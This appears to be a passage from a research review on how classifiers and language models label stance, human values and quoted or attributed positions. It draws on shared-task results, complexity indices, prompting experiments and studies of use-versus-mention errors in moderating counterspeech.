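| Women driving | Qwen 2.5, plain instruction | 0.737 | 0.544 | 0.16 |
| Cars and school terms | ZHR, same approach | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.76 |
| Cars and school terms | JLShen: one model with notes on each target | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.73 |
| Cars and school terms | Qwen 2.5, plain instruction | 0.748 | 0.610 | 0.34 |

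The system that won the first track therefore scored about 0.90 on the two stances and only 0.20 on neutral tweets. Only about 34 of the 352 tweets about women driving are neutral, so the 0.20 is imprecise, but the other leading systems in that track did little better. Albalawi and colleagues say the most widespread failure in both tracks was labelling neutral, informational or irrelevant posts as "favour" or "against". Their examples include news headlines, factual reports about regulations and rhetorical questions that mention the target.

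The organisers partly blame the ranking, since a team that tuned its system for the two-label score had little reason to improve its results on "none". That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and the Arabic model JAIS also had low F1 on "none" for women driving, between 0.14 and 0.26, when the organisers gave them a plain instruction with no tuning.

The account of failures comes from looking through system outputs and the teams' own analyses, and the organisers say it isn't a systematic error study. But the JLShen team reached the same conclusion separately, by inferring from leaderboard scores which labels its system had confused.

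Albalawi and colleagues report that encoders often labelled sarcastic praise "favour". Large models with explicit guidance on how people argue online handled irony better, though the organisers give no counts. The organisers suggest that systems did better on the unrelated targets because opponents of the three-term school year complained openly, and people discussing electric cars mostly wrote about costs and charging, where positive words tend to mean support. If so, some of the 0.94 may reflect tone that happened to match stance. The organisers say their data can't confirm this.

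Much of the data is in Gulf and Saudi dialect, so the error rates may not apply to English, but the same type of error does appear in the English corpus of arguments. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both models confuse "favour" with "against" far less often than Jev, the decision model under evaluation, but their errors involving "neutral" are much closer to Jev's.

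### Texts that leave the target unnamed

Models also make the opposite mistake, labelling a text "none" when it implies a position without stating one. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) studied when each error occurs. Its Stance Inference Complexity Index rates each pair of text and target on seven scales from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The scope alignment scale corresponds to topic, and the polarity–stance gap scale to tone. Niu and Zhang reported accuracy at both ends of four of the scales.

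| Scale | What makes a text score high | Accuracy, easy end | Accuracy, hard end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | It doesn't name the target | 90.9% | 60.7% |
| Scope alignment | It is mainly about a related subject | 88.6% | 62.7% |
| Pragmatic implicitness | It relies on sarcasm, metaphor or hints | – | – |
| Knowledge requirement | The reader must know about a law, event or group | 76.9% | 54.9% |
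| Context dependence | It is a reply or quotation without its context | 74.6% | 60.0% |
| Label ambiguity | More than one label is defensible | – | – |
| Polarity–stance gap | Its sentiment doesn't match its stance | – | – |

The index combines the average rating with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4).

The second term gives heavy weight to a single severe difficulty, so a text with the largest possible polarity–stance gap and no other difficulty scores 0.44 out of 1.

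GPT-4o-mini produced the ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated a sample of 200 and largely agreed with it (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.771). No human checked the ratings, so all three models could make the same errors in judging what makes a text hard. Niu and Zhang also measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, along with that of GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. All four are much older than the leading models in the Arabic competition.

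This is how GPT-4o-mini labelled the SemEval-2016 tweets:

| SICI | Accuracy | Labelled "none" | Labelled "against" | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 24 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 85.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 599 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71.5% | 1.9% | 61.4% | 158 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 57.2% | 16.8% | 70.0% | 250 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 52.2% | 29.4% | 66.8% | 337 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 43.4% | 235 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 64 |

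On the easier tweets, the model mostly erred by labelling tweets "against" when they weren't. The share it labelled "against" peaked at 81.4% for tweets scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and accuracy dipped to 42.3% between 0.4 and 0.5. Above about 0.7, "none" became the most common label. Among the hardest tweets, 87 opposed their target, and the model labelled 68 of those "none". The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the tweet counts add up to 1,667 even without the two missing ranges, while Niu and Zhang say they used 1,249 tweets.

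A "none" label on a hard text is sometimes correct. In VAST, 250 of the 288 hardest texts take no position on the target. Niu and Zhang therefore also combined the two datasets and left out the neutral texts. Accuracy was then 75.5% on texts with an index below 0.45, 60.5% on those between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% on those above 0.70.

The clearest sign of a topic shortcut comes from texts that are about something else and never name the target (those with the maximum score for both scope alignment and target visibility). On SemEval-2016, the model labelled 85.8% of these texts "none", although the correct share was 50.2%. On VAST, it labelled 95.5% "none", close to the correct share of 96.6%, so a researcher who validated the model only on VAST would not have noticed the problem.

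GPT-4o was better overall and labelled far fewer moderately easy tweets "against" (51.4% at its peak). Its accuracy between 0.4 and 0.5 was 70.3%. Between 0.7 and 0.8, however, it labelled 84.3% of tweets "none", compared with 54.5% for GPT-4o-mini. In that range, GPT-4o was more likely to miss implied positions, or at least to abstain.

These results are less informative about tone. When Niu and Zhang removed the polarity–stance gap from the index, the index correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy. They think the ratings on that scale are noisier than the others, but they kept the gap in the index for theoretical reasons.

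### Can better prompts correct the errors?

Niu and Zhang tried fifteen prompting methods on 187 SemEval tweets with an index of at least 0.70. One was the plain prompt, which reached 58.3% accuracy, and a formatting fault made another unusable. None of the other thirteen did better than the plain prompt. Its accuracy is well above the 38% in the table for the same range, so the two analyses must differ in some way that Niu and Zhang don't explain.

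Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer also scored 58.3%, which suggests that the errors aren't random. Adding material from Wikipedia gave 57.8%, and dividing the target into parts gave 55.1%. Having the model reflect on its answer lowered accuracy to 50.8%. Giving it labelled examples lowered accuracy to 47.1%, or 49.2% when the examples had similar complexity ratings. A debate between several copies of the model also scored 47.1%. A version in which the copies represented different cultural camps scored 31.0% and labelled 105 tweets "favour", when only five were.

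Some prompts mainly changed how often the model used each label. When asked to look for indirect stance, the model answered "none" in 77.6% of the 299 cases where the researchers applied that prompt, though only 56% were neutral. With a prompt about whether the text addressed the target, it answered "none" in 92.2% of 154 cases, though only 45.5% were neutral.

Such prompts can still improve the score on a whole dataset. When Niu and Zhang applied a mixture of them to the harder texts in a pool of 2,899, macro F1 rose from 0.592 to 0.630. They attribute the rise to the extra "none" labels offsetting the model's excess of "against" labels. A higher score after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising positions.

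Language models also tend to fall back on neutral labels in other annotation tasks. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 184 Bengali social media posts as positive or negative, while language models marked about 85 on average. Models can err toward "neutral" on one task and away from it on another, so researchers can't assume the direction of the error.

### Negation and emotional language

Pietroń and colleagues sorted their three models' errors by the language in the sentence. They attribute 617 errors to emotional, informal language, 154 to multiple negation, and 6,876 to contrasts marked by words such as "but" or "although". In another 2,030 errors, a model treated a factual or statistical statement as neutral when annotators saw an argument, and gpt-oss-120b made 1,222 of those. The categories total 15,437 errors, so if no error appears in two categories, emotional language accounts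 for about 4% and multiple negation for 1%.

These counts don't show how much emotion or negation raises the error rate, because there is no count of similar sentences that the models labelled correctly. For example, 617 errors would be an error rate of about 62% among 1,000 emotional sentences, but only 6% among 10,000. The one example given for both categories is also a poor illustration of emotion. It is a fairly dry argument that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are not evidence that deterrence has failed. The fine-tuned Llama model labelled it neutral, apparently because it missed the final negation. Pietroń and colleagues do single out this model as especially sensitive to emotional language, which it sometimes mistook for an argument.

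Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 39.7%. The questions tested facts, logic and images, so the rates don't transfer to stance, but they are a reason to check whether an annotator's label changes when a negation reverses a text's position.

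A limited search of work on 2026 models found no comparable result for tone. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) examines dialect and readability. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) uses a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but has it label sentences as positive or negative and as emphatic or hedged. Neither label refers to a target, so the results can't show whether tone affects judgements of position.

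## Do value classifiers detect a commitment to a value or the subject it belongs to?

Many value labels record only that a value is present, so a text that promotes security gets the same label as one that describes a threat to it. Classifiers trained on such labels learn to detect references to a value, and they seem to do this best for values that have a distinct subject, such as protecting the environment. Some datasets do record whether the value is promoted or threatened, but the main recent studies of the largest such dataset leave this out.

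### From a list of values to a classifier

Researchers start with a list of values, usually from one of two theories. Moral Foundations Theory proposes a small set of moral intuitions, each paired with its violation, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. Schwartz's theory treats values as broad goals, and its 2012 version divides his original ten into 19, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

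Early systems looked for words from a list. The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors assign words to a moral foundation and mark them as virtue or vice. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, object that such lists give a word the same value wherever it appears, although "freedom of" and "freedom to" can express different values. The virtue and vice marks also don't show whether a text supports or opposes a value, since "harm" is marked as vice but people who want to prevent harm often use the word.

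Newer classifiers learn from annotated sentences. Scharfbillig and colleagues built what they believe is the largest such collection, with 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. 66 annotators with research experience on values marked each passage that expresses a value, and 21 curators settled their disagreements.

The usual classifier is an encoder that outputs a probability for each of the 19 values. It assigns every value whose probability passes a threshold, so a sentence can receive several values or none (multi-label classification). Obi and colleagues built the classifier for their Value Imprint audit in much the same way.

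### Referring to security, attaining it and constraining it

The annotators of ValuesML also recorded whether a sentence presents each value as attained, constrained or ambiguous. These labels became the basis of ValueEval'24, a competition in the Touché series on analysing arguments. The task description, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), defines societal security as safety and stability in the wider society. Something that makes people safer or healthier attains it, and something that thwarts their safety or health constrains it. Three invented sentences show the difference:

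| Sentence | Refers to societal security? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The new patrols have made the border towns safer. | yes | attained |
| The new patrols have made the border towns more dangerous. | yes | constrained |
| The new patrols will wear green uniforms. | no | – |

A classifier that recognised only the subject, border patrols, would label all three sentences "security" and be right about two. The annotation rules require more than a mention of the subject. Under Touché's rules, for instance, words like "budgets", "costs" and "growth" indicate the value of power over resources only if they are an essential part of the sentence and matter to a decision or its justification.

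Even the direction label does not record commitment. The writer of the second sentence may be complaining because they care about security more than the writer of the first does. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a policy that one speaker says ensures freedom and democracy and another calls a threat to safety. The second speaker presents security as constrained but is still appealing to it. The annotation guidelines also apply "attained" to statements about what ought to happen, such as "We need to do more to protect the environment."

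Commitment often depends on how an author ranks two values. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who defends social media because it encourages free speech, while admitting that it may make people ruder. The argument refers to both values. A direction label could mark free speech as attained and politeness as constrained, but it would not record that the author is willing to give up some politeness for free speech.

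### Scores with and without direction

ValueEval'24 had two sub-tasks, both scored by F1 averaged over the values. In the first, systems identified which of the 19 values a sentence refers to. The second covered only the values that the sentence does refer to, and systems classified each as attained or constrained, so they lost no points there for failing to find a value.

| System | Which values? | Attained or constrained? |
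|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria, 38 outputs | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Hierocles of Alexandria, 19 outputs | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Edward Said | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| BERT baseline | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| John Shelby Spong | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The first sub-task requires a system to find labels that mostly apply to fewer than one sentence in twenty, and random guessing scores 0.06, whereas the second is a choice between two answers. The higher numbers in the last column are therefore not evidence that direction is the easier problem.

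The Hierocles model with 38 outputs apparently had one for each combination of value and direction (attained or constrained), while the model with 19 outputs covered only the values. The 19-output model was 0.01 behind the winner on the first sub-task and scored 0.68 on the second. That is probably about what a system gets with no information on direction, because the scoring counts a value as attained unless the system rates "constrained" higher. A model like this is partly a subject detector. It finds sentences concerned with safety about as well as any competitor, but can't tell an improvement in safety from a threat to it. The annotation rules exclude sentences that merely mention the subject, so the model isn't purely a subject detector.

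The John Shelby Spong system shows the opposite pattern, scoring near chance at finding values but matching the BERT baseline on direction. Perhaps a system can judge direction without identifying the value, just from whether the sentence describes something good or bad. Words such as "crisis" or "improve" would often be enough. If so, tone can confound the direction label just as topic can confound the value label. The scores can't confirm this, and a badly chosen threshold could also explain the 0.07.

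### Detecting values in 74,000 sentences

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, studied the same corpus in a machine-translated English version. They merged the two direction labels into one, so that for each sentence and value

*y* = 1 if attained + constrained > 0, and *y* = 0 otherwise.

A classifier that fits these labels perfectly must give the same answer for examples about safer border towns and examples about more dangerous ones. The results below therefore do not test whether a classifier detects the direction of a stance.

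They first trained the encoder DeBERTa to detect whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1 of 0.74, and they conclude that models can learn this reliably from single sentences. However, 50.8% of the test sentences express a value, so a classifier that labeled every sentence as expressing one would reach an F1 of 2 × 0.508 / (1 + 0.508) = 0.67. DeBERTa's gain of 0.07 over that baseline is fairly small.

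Identifying the particular value is much harder. Given only the sentence, DeBERTa averaged 0.311 over the 19 values. Yeste and Rosso then added other kinds of information:

- With LIWC-22, a dictionary that counts words in psychological and linguistic categories, the score was 0.320.
- With topic features, which estimate how strongly a sentence belongs to each of a set of automatically discovered subjects, it was 0.319.
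- With the previous two sentences and their value labels, it was 0.318.

Combining three such models raised the score to 0.332.

These small gains are weak evidence that subject matters little. An encoder can already infer the subject from the sentence, so a topic feature mostly duplicates information it has. Similarly, Mohammad and colleagues found that sentiment word lists added nothing to a tweet classifier that already had the words as input. A better test of reliance on subject would give a classifier the topic features without the sentence and compare its score with 0.311. The gains are also close to the noise in such experiments. In a later study by the same pair, two training runs with identical settings differed by 0.006.

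A second paper by Yeste and Rosso, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, groups the values into broader categories and finds that extra features mostly have small or inconsistent effects. The exception is the contrast between social and personal values, where the best models used word lists or the names of people and organisations and scored 0.57, compared with 0.43 for models given only the sentence. The paper suggests that these features pick up explicit references to groups, institutions and relationships, but it also attributes much of the gain to threshold tuning. Such references are subject cues, but they are reasonable ones to use here because the contrast is largely about whose interests are at stake.

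The same paper finds that classifiers recognise the language of rules, tradition and order better than the language of novelty and autonomy. The best model scored 0.50 on the first group and 0.34 on the second. The second group's rarity may explain part of the gap, since about 20% of sentences express values from the first group and 8% from the second.

### Some values are easier to find than others

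A third study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), reports the best score any of its systems reached on each value. These scores are slightly inflated, because picking the best of many systems on the test data favours lucky results. The table shows a selection.

| Value | Test sentences | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature (protecting the environment) | 293 | 0.594 |
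| Tradition | 196 | 0.458 |
| Security: societal | 1,151 | 0.450 |
| Conformity: rules (obeying laws and obligations) | 911 | 0.447 |
| Self-direction: action (freedom to decide what to do) | 512 | 0.212 |
| Self-direction: thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas) | 171 | 0.156 |
| Conformity: interpersonal (not upsetting others) | 195 | 0.133 |

Vocabulary is a plausible explanation for this order. Sentences about protecting nature tend to mention forests, emissions or pollution, while a sentence defending people's freedom to decide can be about schools, taxes or medicine. Frequency doesn't explain the order, because self-direction in action appears in more sentences than nature and tradition combined, yet its best score is less than half of either one's. In ValueEval'24, the winning system similarly did best on nature (0.63) and, apart from the very rare value of humility, worst on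 self-direction in thought (0.15).

Heavy reliance on subject could explain this pattern, but so could other causes. Annotators may agree more often about nature, which would make its labels cleaner. Some low scores also reflect confusion between neighbouring values. A sentence about maintaining order can reasonably count as both societal security and obedience to rules, and a classifier that assigns both scores lower if the annotators chose only one.

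Measuring topic leakage would settle this question. Topic leakage is how often a classifier assigns a value to sentences that only mention the value's subject. The corpus should contain many such sentences, because about half of its sentences express no value and nearly all of it covers political subjects. An F1 score doesn't separate these errors from other false positives.

In at least one clear case, a classifier mistook a sentence's subject for a commitment to a value. Yeste and Rosso describe a neutral sentence reporting that house prices had risen by less than 1% in a year. DeBERTa, given only that sentence, labelled it "achievement", apparently because of the language of rising prices. Touché warns annotators against this kind of mistake in its note about "growth" and "costs". One example can't show how common such mistakes are.

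### What the surrounding text changes

The house-price error disappeared when the model received the whole article and some short texts about values, but the overall results of adding context are mixed. Yeste and Rosso compared three inputs: the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two neighbours on either side, and the full document. They trained the two encoders on the task but only gave instructions to the three larger language models.

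| Model | Sentence | Neighbouring sentences | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

Adding the document helped both encoders and hurt all three language models, which date from 2024 and 2025. For the smaller encoder, the largest gains were on hedonism (0.100), face, which means protecting one's public image (0.089), and tradition (0.086). Yeste and Rosso explain that a single sentence may name an event without revealing the motive behind it. Adding the document changed the set of labels on 52.8% of sentences. Of those, 25% became entirely correct, 18% stopped being correct, and the rest were wrong both before and after.

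The surrounding document can supply a motive that a sentence leaves out, but it can also make every sentence seem to be about the article's main subject. This may have misled the language models, although Yeste and Rosso also mention the longer prompts as a reason for the models' lower scores.

The short texts about values came from a collection of 58 definitions, annotation rules and comparisons between similar values. Adding the two texts most similar to each input raised the average score in every comparison, by 0.013 to 0.030. When the researchers used two random texts instead, Gemma lost most of the benefit, so its gain had depended on relevant texts. For DeBERTa-v3-base with the full document, random texts produced a gain of 0.027, and relevant ones added only another 0.003. The encoder seems to have benefited from seeing definitions of values in general.

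Relevant texts could also mislead the model. In one article, a minister argued that a country needed immigration to maintain its living standards. DeBERTa correctly changed its label from caring to societal security after it received the document and texts on societal security. A commissioner in the same article admitted that the authorities should handle irregular arrivals better. The correct label was obedience to rules, but with the retrieved texts the model wrongly added societal security. Yeste and Rosso say that in such errors "topical relevance is mistaken for value expression".

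The retrieval step gives a rough idea of how well text similarity alone can find the correct value. For 41.3% of the sentences that had a correct value, a search using only the target sentence returned at least one text about a correct value in its top two results, compared with 19% for random selection. The search used a general measure of text similarity and no value labels, and much of that similarity probably comes from shared subject matter.

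### New subjects and new kinds of text

A classifier that relies on subject should do worse when the subjects change. The closest test is ValueEval'23, an earlier competition organised by Kiesel and colleagues. It used 9,324 short arguments, each with a premise and a conclusion, and 20 value categories. Most of the arguments came from a collection on controversial topics or from online forums. The organisers reserved two unusual sources for testing: 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, an Islamic religious text, and 80 from *New York Times* articles on the coronavirus pandemic.

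The winning team scored 0.56 on the main test set, 0.40 on the religious text and 0.27 on the news articles. Another team, Hitachi, scored 0.51, 0.34 and 0.34. Both teams scored roughly a third to a half lower on the less familiar religious and news texts than on the main test set, and Hitachi outscored the winning team on the news articles.

It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to new subjects. The main test set already contained conclusions that did not appear in training, because the organisers kept all arguments for the same conclusion in the same split. The winner also had an unusual advantage on the main set, since half of its models were trained further on the full collection from which most of the main arguments came. The other two sources differed in genre, and their arguments had fewer values. About nine in ten arguments in the main set had at least two value categories,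 compared with 33% in the religious text and 41% in the news articles.

F1 can fall when fewer arguments use a value, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of the arguments that use a value and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30% of arguments use the value, its F1 is 0.72. If only 10% do, its F1 is 0.54, because false alarms then outnumber correct detections. A fair test of transfer would hold the share of arguments that use each value constant or report the two error rates separately.

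Researchers also can't tell from a lower score which words misled a classifier. To find out, they would have to remove or replace likely words and see whether the labels changed, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for sentence inference. Yeste and Rosso stay within one corpus in all three of their studies. They explain that moving to another would require matching lists of values that don't correspond one to one, and they leave that for later.

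### Values that come with a subject

Classifiers are arguably right to rely on subject sometimes. Touché defines the value of nature as preservation of the natural environment, so the subject is part of the definition. Rewriting a sentence about cleaning up a river to be about school timetables would remove the reference to this value. By the test that Joshi and colleagues propose, the subject can't be spurious here, because changing it changes the correct label, and a classifier that ignored it would be worse.

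The argument is sound for some values and weak for others. Obedience to rules and societal security have typical subjects, such as courts and armies, but they also appear elsewhere. Self-direction has no subject of its own. Some definitions separate two values that share a subject. According to Touché, protecting a vulnerable group counts as societal security if the motive is to prevent danger, and as universal concern if the motive is empathy or justice. Two politicians could both propose housing refugees and express different values, so knowing that the subject is refugees doesn't help a classifier choose between the two values.

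Even for nature, a sentence can be about the subject without expressing the value. About 2% of the test sentences express this value. Suppose that 4% are about the environment and that half of those express it. A classifier that labelled every environmental sentence as expressing the value would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the best real score of 0.594. A classifier could therefore score fairly well on this value by detecting only the subject.

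How well the subject predicts a commitment to the value also depends on the source. A party manifesto mentions rivers mostly to make promises about them, while a geography textbook mostly describes them. A classifier that learned from manifestos to treat mentions of rivers as a sign of the value would be right much less often on the textbook.

A text's subject is also much better evidence that the text refers to a value than of whether it supports or opposes that value. A campaigner for stricter limits on river pollution and a manufacturer who wants to abolish those limits both write about rivers.

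## What makes instruction data harder to label than tweets or news?

A tweet usually has one author, so a stance label on it normally describes that person's position. A record of instruction data has at least two contributors, the user who wrote the request and the assistant that answered it, and either may voice someone else's view. News articles usually attribute the views they quote, but an assistant may write a one-sided essay without attribution because the user asked for one. A single label on the whole record therefore doesn't show whose position it describes.

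### Seven kinds of record

The invented records below use the same target as before, the claim that the law should allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults. The last three columns give the position a careful reader could attribute to each party.

| Feature | Request and answer | User | Assistant | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two speakers | A user calls legalisation a disgrace. The assistant disagrees and argues that a careful law would be right. | against | for | – |
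| Essay to order | A user asks for a school debate speech in favour of legalisation. The assistant writes it. | unknown | for, on request | – |
| Role-play | A user asks the assistant to play a bishop. The answer begins, "I beg Parliament to keep the ban." | unknown | neither | against (the bishop) |
| Summary | A user asks what a campaign group believes. The assistant answers that, according to the group, the ban makes people die in pain. | neither | neither | for (the group) |
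| Arguments on both sides | A user asks for the main arguments. The assistant lists three for and three against. | neither | neither | both |
| Refusal | A user asks for a leaflet calling for legalisation. The assistant replies that it doesn't write campaign material. | probably for | neither | – |
| Sympathetic wording | A user says their dying mother wants help to end her life. The assistant says it is very sorry and that this must be painful for the family. | neither | neither | probably for (the mother) |

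The assistant's position matters most for studying what a model learns from an answer, because the model is trained to give that answer. In the first record, a classifier that picked up the user's anger would return "against", while the model would be learning to argue for legalisation. In a preference pair, any difference in position between the chosen and rejected answers is what matters.

Essays written to order are harder to interpret. The label "for" correctly describes the debate speech, but the model is learning to write such a speech when asked. If the collection also contains a speech for the other side, the model learns to write both. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, measured how closely answers follow such requests. Three language models rated the answers of GPT 5.4 mini on a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 points in either direction is entirely one-sided. Answers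 averaged 1.38 points towards the favourable end when the request was for a text favourable to AI adoption, and 1.74 points towards the critical end when it was for a critical text. Answers to information requests that leaned the same two ways averaged only 1.00 and 0.56.

Chalkidis concludes that writing requests mostly measure compliance. That seems right, although compliance varied by topic. On climate change, texts requested to argue for urgent action averaged 1.98 points in that direction, while texts requested to argue for the more moderate side averaged only 1.00 point in the other. The model's own leaning apparently still affects what it writes on request, but a researcher can see this only by comparing texts requested for opposite sides.

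Annotators often can't know the user's own opinion from these records. In one real request from the study, a user wants arguments for a paper written from the viewpoint of someone who thinks climate change isn't real, but the user may well think the opposite. Chalkidis told annotators to ask whether a cooperative chatbot would produce one-sided content by following the prompt. This is a good rule for predicting the chatbot's answer, but the resulting label describes the content the user requested and is little guide to what the user believes.

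Role-play raises the same problem but is more misleading, because the bishop's plea is in the first person and sounds sincere. The model learns to speak as an opponent when asked to play one. A label on the record can't show whether that also affects the model's ordinary answers, which is an empirical question.

When an assistant summarizes someone else's position, only a few words of attribution distinguish it from the assistant's own. An answer may name a campaign group once and then list its claims without repeating the attribution. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time, like several of the value classifiers described earlier, would then receive those claims without any attribution.

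Both the two-sided list and the refusal would normally be labelled "neither", but they teach different behaviour. Chalkidis notes that a neutral rating can cover even-handed answers, answers that decline to commit and ambivalent ones. If a collection such as WildChat contains many refusals, a high neutral share may partly reflect how often the assistant declined to help. Refusals can also favour a side, as when an assistant refuses to write the leaflet for legalisation but writes one against it. This is visible only when the two records are compared.

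Tone is most likely to mislead when the wording is sympathetic. The assistant in the last record expresses sorrow for a family, which is compatible with any view of the law. "You're right that the law is cruel" would express a stance because it agrees with a claim. Similarly, for requests, the guidelines in Chalkidis's study treat a user who finds the immigration debate exhausting and wants an explanation as neutral, since an emotive tone isn't by itself a stance.

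### Can models tell use from mention?

The fullest experiment on quoted positions comes from work on counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false claims. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. It applies the philosophical distinction between using a phrase and mentioning it. A person who calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, while a person who replies that this description is inaccurate only mentions it.

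The researchers took 1,826 pairs from existing datasets, each with a harmful statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. Some replies to vaccine misinformation were real social media posts, and recruited participants wrote the rest. To check that the replies repeated the harmful language, the researchers measured the longest run of text shared by each statement and its reply, which averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators also read a sample of 160 texts and found that every statement used the harmful phrase and every reply mentioned it. These aren't minimal pairs, because the replies also differ from the statements in tone, length and much else.

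The models had to determine whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language and, in a separate task, whether the text was hateful or misinformation. The table gives each model's error rate.

| Model | Hate speech: reply taken for use | Hate speech: reply labelled hateful | Misinformation: reply taken for use | Misinformation: reply labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 34.4% | 26.1% |
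| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 23.4% | 10.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks best on the first task only because it answered "mention" so often. It misclassified 49.8% of the misinformation as mention, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 misclassified a fifth of the replies to hate speech as use, but labelled fewer than half that number hateful. It evidently recognised some replies as harmless even when it got the use-mention question wrong.

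An older RoBERTa classifier trained to detect fake news behaved almost exactly like the topic reader in the assisted dying example. It labelled 94.9% of the misinformation as fake, but also 97.9% of the replies correcting it.

Subject matter affected the language models too. GPT-4 labelled 12.2% of replies about hatred of Jewish people as hateful, but only 0.8% of replies about hatred of migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar gap (14.2% and 0.4%). It also caught 98.1% of the hate speech against Jewish people but only 53.6% of that against migrants, so it seems to have had a lower threshold for calling a text hateful when the subject was Jewish people.

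The researchers also compared the wording of corrections the models misclassified with that of corrections they classified correctly. "Vaccine", "mRNA" and "gene" were more common in the misclassified ones, while "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in the others. For GPT-4, the word most strongly associated with error was "please". The models may therefore have mistaken polite corrections for misinformation more often than angry ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the polite replies may also have been the ones about gene therapy. But assistants nearly always correct people politely, so anyone labelling instruction data should check for this error.

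GPT-4 made more errors on corrections that contained quotation marks, although the marks ought to make corrections easier to label. It labelled 25.0% of these corrections as misinformation, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Judging from the percentages, probably only about 20 corrections had quotation marks, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Teaching the distinction

The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through its prompt. One version defined use and mention and stated that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful. Another gave worked examples, and a third combined the two and asked the model to reason step by step.

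| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies labelled hateful | Hate speech caught | Replies labelled misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Definition and instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Both, with reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The combined prompt removed 83% of the errors on replies to hate speech and 59% of those on replies to misinformation, and it missed only slightly more of the harmful texts. Step-by-step reasoning wasn't tested alone, so it isn't clear how much of the extra gain came from the distinction itself. The increase in missed texts was much larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which caught 27% less misinformation with the combined prompt. Part of that model's improvement probably came from applying the misinformation label less often to all texts.

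Still, this result is better than the one Niu and Zhang got when they tried to improve stance labels by prompting. This is likely because the new instruction specified whether repeating a harmful claim to reject it counts as harmful, which the original prompt had left unclear. A stance prompt for instruction data is similarly ambiguous if it doesn't specify whose position to label.

### Later evidence

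A limited search found no repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. The closest later studies test related problems and have mixed results.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. All five wrongly flagged counterspeech, and they frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The problem therefore affects commercial services as well as research models, though these services are dedicated moderation tools, not LLM annotators with a custom prompt.

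Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, came closer to a controlled test. They wrote 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence in each pair reports calling a woman a slur, and the other says that doing so is wrong. The best of five small classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs. Its only mistakes were labelling 14 of the 72 abusive sentences as harmless. A large language model got every pair right, but this is weak evidence of how well current models would handle real conversations, because the model had helped to write the test and the sentences are short and formulaic.

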